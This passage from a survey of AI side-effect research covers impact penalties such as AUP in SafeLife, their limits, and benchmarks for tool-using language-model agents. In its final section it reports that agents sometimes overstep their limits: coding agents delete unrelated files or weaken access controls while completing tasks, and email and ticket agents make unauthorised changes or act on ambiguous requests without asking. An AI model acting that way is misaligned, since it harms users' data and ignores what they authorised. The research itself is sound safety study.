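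Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning that protected other agents' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one problem by adding irrelevant ones, the time to find the plan that changed the fewest facts rose from 7 to 164 seconds.

### A learned auxiliary reward in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the tasks to test whether agents can avoid side effects in complex environments. It cautioned that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

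*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP for this purpose. The agent earned a reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect the reward, but the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them compared with what would have happened without it.

Training had three stages. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how high the agent could push this number from each state. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the task with a penalty for actions that changed how high it could push the number. The agent was never told that green cells mattered, and it is not known what the number represents.

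| Task | Side effects, compared with the same learner without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy | 28% | higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These results are averages over about 18 runs per task, on the same levels the agents trained on. They depended heavily on the levels. When the researchers repeated the easy building task to compare settings, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. When every episode used a new level, AUP still had fewer side effects than the learner without a penalty.

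They also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. When there were more green cells, and when the task was to remove red ones, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less task reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered around and usually earned nothing. Comparing cells directly can therefore prevent side effects better than AUP when nothing else changes the environment. Otherwise, like other penalties with a starting-state baseline, it also penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause.

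Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, although using more had helped in the small grid worlds. They suspect that one reward is often enough because destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most rewards. A penalty based on named facts would have made it easier to find out what the agent was protecting.

### Unlisted features

Zhang and colleagues' questions and a count of changed facts both fail to protect anything that the description leaves out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar regard such gaps as inevitable, whether people write the model or a program learns it. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their planner works only if the facts can show, for example, whether a vase is broken.

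Planning models learned from data are expected to have larger vocabularies, which could represent more side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may then become an important problem for symbolic planners too. A larger vocabulary would let a planner detect more damage, but the planner would also take longer and count more harmless changes as side effects.

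A learned measure doesn't need a list, but it can also have gaps. If SafeLife's single number had happened not to depend on green cells, the penalty wouldn't have depended on them either. AUP also protects only what the agent itself could do. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same objection. Including other agents' goals solves this problem only for the agents and goals on the list.

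### Wanted changes

Some tasks require irreversible changes. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. They argue that the penalty only has to be small compared with the task reward for the agent to still do the task. Suppose breaking either a vase or some eggs gives a deviation of 0.5, the shortcut past the vase saves time worth 0.1, and the omelette is worth 10. Any penalty weight β between 0.2 and 20 then makes the agent avoid breaking the vase but still break the eggs.

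This works because breaking the vase gains the agent only a little. If breaking it saved time worth 10, no β would separate the two cases. Klassen and colleagues' planner avoids the trade-off by putting the task first. Every plan for making an omelette breaks eggs, so the planner allows that and minimises other changes. But it would also allow any damage the task required. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order, so that the agent first rules out unacceptable harm and then pursues its own goal with the remaining actions.

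### Penalties that stop the agent from acting

If the penalty is too large, the safest policy is to do nothing. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn auxiliary rewards. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the agent received 1 − λ for finishing. With λ above 1, it never finished. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

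Turner and colleagues recommend starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In SafeLife they instead raised λ gradually during training, so that the agent learned the task before the penalty mattered much. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case: agents trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome had a success rate of zero in every run. The best remedy combined the outcome reward with credit for following the rules, some demonstrations of following them, and a gradual change in the settings during training.

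A larger penalty may also fail to make the agent more careful. *TAP* (2026) examines GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth causes damage. After rescaling, the damaging attempt gets −√7 ≈ −2.65, whether its original reward was −1 or −100. In the experiments, when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, most episodes in risky situations still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting.

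The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting, but it can discourage useful repairs. If an agent has opened a window and the wind is about to blow over a vase, doing nothing now lets the vase break. AUP penalises closing the window because that changes the outcome, even though the agent caused the danger. A penalty for losses alone would allow the repair but not encourage it.

### Side effects of agents that use software tools

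Recent research applies these ideas to language models that edit files or send email. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give such agents a penalty of the same form as AUP's and adjust its weight automatically to keep unwanted outcomes near a chosen rate. Most of the other studies measure side effects without penalising them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes its task but also deletes unrelated files, corrupts data or weakens access controls.

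*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses named changes and a list of permissions:

side effects = changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

The program records each change as a tool, an action, an object and the modified fields. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email, commenting on the linked support ticket counts as a side effect. The test has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Eleven models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced several of the eleven, so current rates may differ.

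Excluding ambiguous requests, 4.1% of runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorised change. Including them raises the figure to 12.8%, which is somewhat misleading because the program automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous request as met. Ambiguous requests were the bigger problem, such as when two emails matched the user's description. The agent acted without asking which one the user meant in 38.8% of such tasks, despite instructions to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask when a new task had an ambiguous contact. Zhang and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by treating anything without explicit permission as locked.

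The permission list measures whether the user allowed a change, but not how much harm it did. It also doesn't cover actions that only read information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in settings where reading something can permanently prevent a change the agent needs to make later. Relative reachability would detect this loss if the model of the environment included the effect of reading, since reading would make some states unreachable.
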